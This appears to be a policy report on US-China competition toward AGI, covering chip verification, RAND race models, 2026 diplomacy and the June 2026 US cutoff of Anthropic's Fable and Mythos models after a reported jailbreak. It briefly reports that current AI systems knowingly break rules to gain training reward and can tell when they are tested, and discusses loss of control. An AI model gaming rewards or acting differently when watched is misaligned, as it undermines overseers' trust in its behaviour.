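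The proposed US Chip Security Act would require companies to verify where advanced chips are. The industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements potentially infeasible. But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing.

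Chips outside the system are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and missed every smaller one. A state might be able to hide even a site with 100,000 H100s, though this would be difficult.

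Whether a hidden site with 10,000 H100s matters depends on the limit that states agree on. Running at a typical 40 percent of full speed, the chips could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. That would exceed the limits of 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations per model in two of the proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten examine, but not the limit of 10²⁷ in two others. As algorithms improve, states would have to lower the limit to keep blocking models of the same capability, and smaller hidden sites would then be enough to exceed it.

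### AI as an aid to monitoring and prediction

AI could make some of this checking easier. Rendall and colleagues think AGI could help monitor arms-control agreements and make leaders less likely to make errors of judgement. Software already searches satellite images for data centres. Petrie and colleagues suggest that AI systems could also help write and test verification software, and help intelligence agencies find secret stockpiles of chips.

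Better analysis would help most when governments interpret the same facts differently, and less when they have different facts. Two equally good systems would still produce different assessments if only one had information about a hidden cyber intrusion. In the shared forecasting that Kreps proposes, each government would also have a reason to supply false information about its own strength, just as it does in ordinary bargaining.

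Forecasts of war may stay poor even with honest information. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even a very capable AI could not predict with certainty whether the United States and China would be at war in a given year, because too many small events affect the outcome. Mueller adds that there have been few wars to learn from. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI could flood leaders with data in a crisis and help third parties deceive them. Leaders might then have more information than in past crises but less time to decide what to believe.

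## Why rivals race and what could restrain them

Two governments may race towards AGI even if each knows exactly how strong the other is. If each gains by speeding up, no matter what the other does, both will speed up, even if both would prefer to go slowly. In the RAND paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when this happens and when restraint is possible.

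### RAND's race model

In the model, two identical countries each choose between a baseline path to AGI and an accelerated path that puts less effort into reducing risk. They choose once, without seeing each other's choice, and exactly one of them will build AGI first. Four quantities determine the payoffs:

- A is the payoff to the country that builds AGI first.
- B is the payoff to the other country, which can still adopt the technology afterwards.
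- x is the chance that a country on the baseline path gets there first when its rival accelerates. It is less than one half.
- c is the cost to both countries if either accelerates. It covers loss of control over the AI, misuse such as new biological weapons, and conflict between great powers.

If both countries choose the same path, each has an even chance of being first.

If one country accelerates, both lose c whatever its rival does, so the rival's choice affects only its own chance of being first. Accelerating raises that chance from x to 0.5, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). This is positive whenever being first is better than being second, so the rival's best reply is always to accelerate too.

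Now suppose that the rival stays on the baseline path. Accelerating raises the chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth the same amount as before, but it also brings about c. It pays only if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

When this holds, accelerating is each country's best choice whatever the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the report's title. Both countries accelerate, neither is more likely to be first than if both had held back, and both bear c. When c is larger than the left-hand side, both staying on the baseline path is also an equilibrium, meaning neither country can gain by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this situation a coordination game.

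For example, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.25, which makes accelerating worth 0.25 × 80 = 20 before any cost. If c is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. The first number in each cell is Country 1's payoff:

| c = 10 | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| Country 1: accelerated | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

If c is 30, they are in a coordination game:

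| c = 30 | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| Country 1: accelerated | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

Greater danger makes restraint possible in the second game but doesn't guarantee it. Accelerating always gains a country 20, but also loses it 30 if the rival holds back. A country should therefore hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds (20/30) likely to do the same. If c were 100 instead of 30, a chance of more than one in five would be enough.

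The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that both countries suffer the damage c even if the careful one builds AGI first. If only hastily built AGI caused the damage, holding back would preserve a one-in-four chance of avoiding it. Holding back would then be the better choice if c were above 80, even if the rival accelerated.

### Repetition and verification

Governments can revise their plans as they go, and RAND's second model allows for this. In each round, nobody builds AGI with probability p. If so, both countries collect interim returns, such as income from better AI products, and choose again. The game ends when someone builds AGI.

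Suppose the two countries agree to stay on the baseline path, and each will accelerate for good if it catches the other cheating. A cheat then has a head start for one round only, and the head start matters only if AGI arrives in that round. If the interim returns are the same on every path, the agreement holds when

c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B)

With a 10 percent chance of AGI in each round, c in the example must exceed only 2 instead of 20. Repetition therefore makes restraint possible even with the numbers that produced a prisoner's dilemma.

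Cheating has to come to light quickly, however. If it takes k rounds to detect, the cheat has k rounds in which to reach AGI with a head start, and 1 − pᵏ replaces 1 − p in the formula:

| Rounds before detection | Lowest c that deters cheating, 10% chance of AGI per round | The same, 50% chance per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 17.5 |
| 6 | 9.4 | 19.7 |
| Never detected | 20 | 20 |

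Rivals can most easily keep an agreement when AGI looks distant. Once AGI looks close, even a short delay in detection makes cheating almost as attractive as having no verification would, so the sealed chips and location checks that might reveal cheating would have to be in place well before then.

Commercial rewards can also undermine restraint. Suppose a country accelerating alone earns 2 more per round than it would on the baseline path. With a 10 percent chance of AGI per round, an average of nine rounds pass before AGI arrives, so the bonus adds up to 18. If the countries had to fix their paths at the start and could not respond to cheating, c would have to exceed 38 for restraint to hold. If they could detect and punish cheating after one round, 3.8 would be enough.

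Repeated play doesn't encourage cooperation in every model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents another RAND model, in which the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but each does best by sabotaging the other. Repeated play makes the competition worse, as do the prospect of "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or misaligned AI. In both models, restraint depends on governments seeing a large common danger.

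### The three risks of a race

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a country that races runs three risks. It may lose the race, since at most one side can win. It may cause a war, because a race makes each side fear a shift in power and adds to the pressure to automate military decisions, possibly including nuclear ones. And whoever builds superintelligence may lose control of it.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why a race makes loss of control more likely. Building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. A race leaves less time, less money and fewer researchers for the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Racing also makes joint safety research harder and encourages secrecy, so outsiders are less likely to notice mistakes. If developers disagree about what is safe, the least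 cautious one decides for everybody.

Loss of control also changes the payoffs. RAND's c is a fixed cost that leaves the winner's prize intact, whereas a winner that loses control has no prize. Suppose that instead of c, accelerating brings a probability r that the AI escapes control and both countries lose everything. A country that accelerates alone now expects 80 × (1 − r), compared with 60 if both hold back. Accelerating stops paying once r exceeds 25 percent. Other views of defeat and catastrophe give different limits:

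| Value of coming second | Value of losing control | Highest r at which accelerating alone pays |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 25% |
| 0 | 0 | 33% |
| 20 | −100 | 11% |

The middle row describes a government that thinks coming second is as bad as catastrophe. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's warning that such thinking, like the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control. The last row describes a government that also counts what its people would lose in a catastrophe.

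Evidence makes the risk r credible, but nobody knows how large it is. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043, though such AI might still be stoppable. Current systems provide more direct evidence. Some knowingly break rules to earn a reward in training, and can often tell when someone is testing them.

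If the risk r is fixed, a country whose rival accelerates still does best to accelerate too, because the danger exists either way. But two racing countries probably create more danger than one. If joining the race adds enough risk, a country does better to hold back even when its rival won't. RAND lists this possibility among the extensions its model leaves out, and it may be the most important of them.

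### The case for racing

In both payoff tables, a country does worst when it holds back while its rival accelerates. If China will pursue AGI at full speed whatever the United States does, American restraint may mainly affect which country develops it first.

Aschenbrenner also argues in Situational Awareness that a lead can make AI safer, because only a healthy lead for the United States and its allies will leave a margin for error when superintelligence arrives. The leader could use part of its lead for extra alignment work at the most dangerous point. If Chinese models trail by about seven months, for instance, American developers could pause for several months and still be ahead. The leader could also negotiate from strength for an international regime to stop superintelligence from spreading.

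But the leader cannot use the time it spends on safety to gain a military advantage, and it raced because it feared losing that advantage. Racing harder may not lengthen the lead either, because the rival can speed up too.

Rendall and colleagues add that the plan requires China to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking it, and then either to accept American terms or to be disarmed with tolerable losses. It also requires an American government that wants to use its lead to work on safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would be aligned. An American monopoly on superintelligence might even help someone become a dictator in the United States.

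These objections weaken the claim that a lead improves safety more than the claim that restraint is useless against a determined rival. Whether restraint is useless depends on what China is trying to do.

### Whether there is one race

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first. They see neither the secrecy nor the tight technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and Beijing's public statements do not suggest that it is trying to beat the United States. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", including technology companies with an interest in lighter regulation.

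China's chip purchases suggest that reaching AGI soon may not be its government's top priority. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported a "paucity of orders" for it because China is trying to build its own supply of chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. A government that cared above all about reaching AGI soon would probably want every H200 it could get. But a government that expected a long contest and feared that Washington might cut off supplies could also put its own industry first.

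Chinese commentators describe a race, though not necessarily one to superintelligence. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining an advantage. They pointed to China's new AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, and expected American curbs to make China more self-sufficient. Abraham and colleagues likewise note evidence that the United States concentrates on frontier models and China on spreading AI through its economy.

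None of this can rule out a secret AGI programme, and China's aims may change. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. They also warn that American talk of a race could persuade Beijing to join one.

The US government says much more openly that it wants to win. Its AI action plan of July 2025 is called *Winning the Race*, and President Donald Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. Bessent said in November 2026 that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

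American policy has been less consistent than these statements. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing H200 sales. It then tightened them in November 2026, including for overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

If the two countries want different things, RAND's assumption of identical payoffs is wrong. A government that expects most of its gains to come from adopting AI widely may think that coming second is not much worse than coming first, which in the model gives it less reason to accelerate. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) compares the competition to an athletic contest with several events and argues for putting resilience and risk management at the centre of national AI strategy.

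### Making second place survivable

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to live safely through the arrival of AGI, whoever builds it and whenever it comes. The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would achieve less, and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they evolved. The strategy, written for RAND, draws on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

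In RAND's race model, a successful Rideout strategy would raise B, the payoff to the country that comes second. Suppose B rises from 20 to 70 in the prisoner's dilemma above. Coming first is now worth only 30 more than coming second, so a country gains 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 by accelerating, less than the 10 it loses by doing so. It is then an equilibrium for both countries to hold back, even though AGI is no less dangerous.

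Joint restraint is an agreement between the United States and China to develop AGI more slowly. It reduces the danger directly, but each side has to trust the other or verify what it is doing. The United States could begin Rideout alone, and would still benefit from it if China raced.

Rideout offers little protection against a superintelligence that nobody controls, since spare data centres and better defences are meant for an enemy that the United States could deter or survive. China might also see some of the new countermeasures as preparations for an attack. Each country decides based on its own B, so American resilience does nothing to reassure China about coming second. Chip controls may worry China more, by making second place worse for it.

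The two approaches can support each other. In the coordination game above, a country had to be more than two-thirds confident that its rival would hold back. If B were 70 for both countries, a little over 25 percent would be enough. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines both approaches in a proposal for mutual restraint, assurance and resilience, as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

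Rendall and colleagues think rivals might cooperate on safety research even if limits on AI fail. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

In RAND's model, safer AI could also encourage racing. If research reduces the harm from racing (c) from 30 to 10, the coordination game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries that would have held back and received 60 each now race and receive 50 each, while two that would have raced anyway receive 50 each instead of 30. Sharing safety research is therefore most valuable when an agreement to slow down is unlikely, as it seems to be now.

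### The "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND has tested how people reason about such choices in its "Day After AGI" exercises, two-hour simulations in which players advise the US president during an AI crisis. Girven, who works on the project, counts 52 runs across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 players a run.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players first learned from US intelligence that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. A leading American company then said it had passed a performance threshold it regarded as AGI, and asked for government support.

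Players who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. This belief also affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but destabilize relations with China. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those who stressed safety were more willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with Beijing.

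These differences fit the model, in which the choice depends on how the gain from being first compares with the shared danger. The exercises cannot show that belief in a first-mover advantage caused the aggressive advice, because people who already favoured a tough line on China may also have been more likely to believe in it. All the players also worked from a scenario in which China was racing, which is the premise most in doubt. Still, players given the same facts reached different conclusions, and they wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a lead in AGI would last.

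### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI regulation at a summit in May 2026. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the first US-China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration.

The clearest written commitments date from Xi's visit to Washington in September. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, lists a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced the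 incident channel and faster work on military communication. The summit produced no major breakthrough, but analysts told CBS that the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

Xinhua calls the dialogue between the two governments the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", while the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name does not mean the two countries have agreed to discuss limits on systems far more capable than people.

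Officials' accounts of the results of their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, vary. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement to establish minimum guardrails. In *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026), from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, Trump says that he and Xi agreed to work out joint safety measures, which would mean that the content of those measures is still to be decided.

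Bessent gave the most specific account the next day. He first said that humans should be involved in any military decision made with AI, then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that chose and killed a single soldier without human approval would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

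These steps could make an accidental war less likely, but none of them limits how fast either country develops AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology. Bessent said competition for the lead in AI would not affect the understanding on military use. The Commerce Department tightened the chip controls three days before the two leaders met. Xi and Trump are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

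## Dependence on an ally's AI and the June 2026 cutoff

Most American allies have no frontier models of their own and rent access to them from American companies. For eighteen days in June 2026, a US government order to one of those companies cut off nearly all users of two of the world's most capable models. The order is now the main evidence in a debate over whether allies can rely on American AI.

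### Abandonment and entrapment

Allies fear both being deserted (abandonment) and being dragged into a partner's conflict (entrapment). In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), Glenn Snyder explained why reducing one fear tends to increase the other. A state that commits itself firmly gives its ally less reason to leave, but finds it harder to stay out of the ally's quarrels. The ally may also take more risks because it can count on support. The state that needs the alliance more usually worries more about abandonment, so it concedes more often.

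With AI, abandonment could mean losing access to a model during a cyberattack. Entrapment could mean going along with American policies, such as export controls on China or a military campaign, for fear of losing access. The United States has reason to worry too, because if an ally used an American model to attack another country's networks, that country might blame Washington.

The European Union faced both fears in June. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, reports that the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain alliance, after France received informal guarantees that members would not have to copy US chip controls. Those guarantees reduced the risk of entrapment, but the EU's most senior digital official, Roberto Viola, also wanted guaranteed access to American chips and models and did not get even an informal promise of it.

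### Leverage from a network hub

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how a state can turn this kind of dependence into leverage. Networks for money, data and trade tend to grow around a few hubs, because new users gain most by joining the hub that others already use. A state with legal power over a hub can monitor what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). SWIFT, the Belgian organisation that carries payment messages between banks, is an example of both. The United States searched SWIFT's records for terrorist financing after 2001, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure.

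AI has hubs mainly because frontier models cost so much to train that only a few companies have one. Most customers use these models over the internet, on servers that the developer controls. The developer can therefore cut off access (a chokepoint) and, to some extent, monitor use (a panopticon). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company keeps customers' data from its Fable model for 30 days to detect misuse. Anthropic has also promised to tell US officials about significant patterns of misuse. These are reasonable security measures, but they mean a foreign ministry using Fable leaves a month of its requests with an American company.

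Allies control hubs too. The Daily Star's *Anthropic becomes a cautionary sovereign-AI fable* points out that Anthropic's models depend on chips from Taiwan's TSMC and machines from the Dutch company ASML. However, if these companies stopped supplying the United States, American developers could keep using the chips they already had. A foreign user of an American model has no such reserve:

| What the ally imports | What it still has after a cutoff | How long it can carry on |
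|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Its reserves | Months. Most members of the International Energy Agency must hold at least 90 days of net oil imports |
| Spare parts | Its equipment and the parts in store | Often years. Iran kept some American F-14 fighters flying for decades after supplies stopped in 1979 |
| AI chips | The chips it has installed | Years, though they fall behind newer ones |
| A hosted model | Only what the model has already produced | No time at all, unless it can switch to another model |

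The work an AI model has already done can still be valuable after a user loses access to it. If a power company has used a model to find and repair flaws in its software, the repairs remain. The company can also switch to another model, so its loss is the difference between the model it had and the next best one it can get. That difference matters most in cybersecurity, because the company may face an attacker with a better model and new software keeps introducing flaws.

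Governments also get more warning about chip controls, because Washington usually sets them through published rules. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), for example, describes a rule that allows advanced chips to go to approved entities in the United Arab Emirates. Anyone can read such a rule and plan around it, but the June cutoff came in a private letter on a Friday evening.

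### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, using the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable had strong protections against misuse and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations doing defensive cybersecurity work under Project Glasswing. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiations.

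Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way to get round Fable's safeguards, and the US government learned of it. At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes its main requirement, that Anthropic get a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality at short notice, so that night it shut off both models for all customers but kept its other models available.

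Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the restrictions, but an administration official gave several to Axios that day. Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that Anthropic had not agreed to the government's request to pause the release. The official also said the model had to stay locked down until the US government's national security apparatus had been hardened, which might take a few weeks. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the order was a last resort after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

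Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but some officials seem to have come to agree. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites a New York Times report that some of those involved later considered the document that had caused the alarm misleading.

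The government consulted few people before deciding. According to Christakis, it neither consulted nor notified its allies, and it reportedly gave Anthropic a ninety-minute ultimatum. The National Security Agency had received the finding earlier, but the New York Times reported that the agency took no part in the decision.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos again. The list had more than 100 companies and institutions, according to a Reuters report cited in The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*, and Anthropic described them as US organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable remained unavailable to all organisations and individuals, including those on the list.

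Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Foreign members of Project Glasswing still had to wait for Mythos while Anthropic discussed their access with the government. Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing and research. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick described the two weeks of talks as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

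### The legal instrument

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce has often used them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

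Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against diverting exports to the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown, a law firm, sees several new steps in how Commerce applied them:

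- It seems to have treated a model as controlled technology, whereas an earlier rule had covered only model weights, the numbers that make up a model.
- It treated use of a model over the internet as an export. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had taken the view that remote use of cloud software is not one.
- It applied a rule about particular countries to every foreigner in the world, including citizens of America's closest allies.

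In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the legal authority plausible but doubts that it clearly covers remote use. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, presumably because members thought existing law did not cover it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, and Commerce withdrew it while the case was pending.

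Farrell and Newman stress that a state needs suitable laws and institutions at home to exploit a hub, so the doubts about this order limit American leverage somewhat. But a lawsuit is little help to an ally in an emergency, because a cutoff takes effect within hours and a court may take months to decide.

### How allies reacted

The European Commission's response was fairly restrained. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, saw the order as further evidence that Europe needed more technological sovereignty, and added that security measures should not discriminate against partners. After the controls ended, Regnier told Axios that the Commission wanted to intensify its talks with Anthropic about Mythos. In the meantime, the Commission had access to an OpenAI cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

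French politicians from the far left to the far right were much angrier. Philippe Latombe, a member of parliament, called the order a clear case of a "kill switch", and the former prime minister Gabriel Attal said that "the AI wars have started". The British MP Al Carns, a former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers were studying and hospitals were piloting, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode before the G7 summit as a warning about relying too heavily on American technology.

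G7 leaders met in France a few days after the order and discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the best American models, but they don't seem to have agreed on a scheme. During the summit, the conservative outlet Human Events reported that Washington would not let the other members use Anthropic's most advanced models (*Trump admin will not give G7 allies access*, 2026).

"Trusted partner" has no settled meaning. Ten days before the cutoff, President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* notes that the order does not define the term. In Lutnick's letter of 26 June the term referred to organisations on an American list, while at the G7 it referred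 to allied countries. A country could join a G7 scheme without its banks or hospitals being on Lutnick's list.

Partners might also want a say in the rules. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, argued in Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* that partners should help set controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed". Helping to set them would reduce partners' fear of abandonment, but it would also make them partly responsible for American restrictions on other countries.

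### A kill switch or a clumsy safety measure

Some people who call the episode a "kill switch" mean that Washington can cut allies off overnight, as the June cutoff proved. Rozenshtein uses the term mainly for this practical effect, which reached Americans as well as foreigners. Others mean that Washington aimed the cutoff at its allies, and the main dispute is over this claim.

Reiners thinks European fears were overblown. He argues that the administration reacted hastily to an alleged jailbreak and used the only tool it had. He also argues that a government that wanted to coerce its allies could do so in ways less harmful to itself than making its most profitable companies stop serving customers.

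Christakis, a law professor in France, supports this reading with two further points. The government reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for all users, including Americans. And no other law gave it a quick way to force a withdrawal:

- Emergency economic powers require the president to declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad.
- The Defense Production Act is better suited to directing production than to stopping it.
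- No agency can recall AI software as the Food and Drug Administration can act against unsafe products.

Export controls could take effect immediately, but they apply to foreigners and not to Americans at home. The same was true of the 1990s controls on strong encryption. On this view, the order singled out foreigners because of the law it relied on, not because it was aimed at allies.

The lack of any demand on allies also supports Christakis and Reiners. A state that uses a cutoff for coercion normally tells its target what it must do to end the cutoff, and there is no sign that Washington asked any allied government for anything. It did make demands of Anthropic, which made several commitments within eighteen days, so if the order was coercive, its target was the company.

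Other facts fit this reading less well. The cutoff affected Americans and foreigners alike, as Christakis stresses, but only until 26 June. After that, approved American organisations could use Mythos while allied ones waited. The official who spoke to Axios on the first day also wanted to keep the model locked down until American systems were secure, although allied power grids and hospitals needed protection too.

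Distinguishing between Americans and foreigners was also a poor way to prevent attacks. It would have stopped a French engineer from defending a hospital without stopping an American criminal from attacking one. If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, as Anthropic found, the order did little to hinder attackers anywhere.

On this evidence, the cutoff was more likely a clumsy safety measure than deliberate coercion. That only partly reassures allies, because a partner may fail to help them without being hostile, if it is looking after itself. In June the United States dealt with its own security first and told its allies afterwards.

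The episode is weaker evidence of how much damage a cutoff would do. Fable had been available for three days, so few organisations can have depended on it, and its users could return to the models they had used the week before. A country would suffer far more if it lost every American frontier model after its hospitals, banks and armed forces had relied on them for years.

### What it cost the United States

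Reiners's argument depends on a cutoff harming the country that orders it, as this one did. Everyone lost access to both models, including American customers, some of whom used Mythos to protect infrastructure. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a cybersecurity researcher who called the order an "own goal" for national defence.

Investors in Anthropic also faced losses, since the company was preparing to go public. The forecaster FutureSearch modelled a bad outcome in which Anthropic would be worth $627 billion after 90 days if the ban continued, compared with about $720 billion once the government had lifted it. The central forecast stayed near $1.1 trillion.

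The order may do the most harm by leading foreign customers to look for other suppliers. Farrell and Newman expect this whenever a state exploits a hub. Axios's *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) compares the order to China's cutoff of rare earths, which led other countries to look for their own supplies. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that buyers may accept inferior technology if they think they can rely on it.

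Whether organizations switch to local AI depends on how likely they think another cutoff is. McKinsey estimates that local AI services can cost 10 to 30 percent more, according to The Daily Star. A hospital group that spends $1 million a year on American AI would pay an extra $100,000 to $300,000 a year to switch. If it puts the chance of a serious cutoff at 1 in 100 each year, switching makes sense only if a cutoff would cost it more than $10 million to $30 million. If it raises that estimate to 1 in 10 after the June cutoff, a loss of $1 million to $3 million is enough. A few hospitals and power companies might switch at those odds, but most businesses probably would not. The calculation assumes that the local service is as good as the American one.

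A future cutoff could do the United States much less harm. The June order did so much harm largely because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones. A list of approved organisations solves that problem. The government could remove one country's ministries or companies from the list while everyone else kept access, and the developer would lose only a few customers. By ending the cutoff this way, Washington may have gained a more effective means of coercion than it had before.

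The United States could also reduce the quality of an ally's access without ending it. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that different countries may receive different versions of the same American system. Fable and Mythos already show how this could work, since they are one model with two levels of access to its cyber capabilities.

### Access rules since July

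The US government still helps decide who gets new models. On the day Lutnick partly reopened access to Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts that OpenAI launched the model more widely after the administration approved a wider release in July. The executive order of 2 June had explicitly stated that its provisions should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

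Later that month, the US government began deciding which organisations could get early access to advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The White House described participation in this programme, Gold Eagle, as voluntary, but people familiar with it told CNBC that it was not. Shortly before NATO's July summit in Ankara, Stanciuc expected the allies to argue about access informally, outside the official sessions.

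In August the administration completed a framework for reviewing new models but did not publish it. People briefed on it told Axios that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and gives the government 30 days to examine them before release. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. By mid-October the framework was still unpublished, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed points still in doubt, including whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

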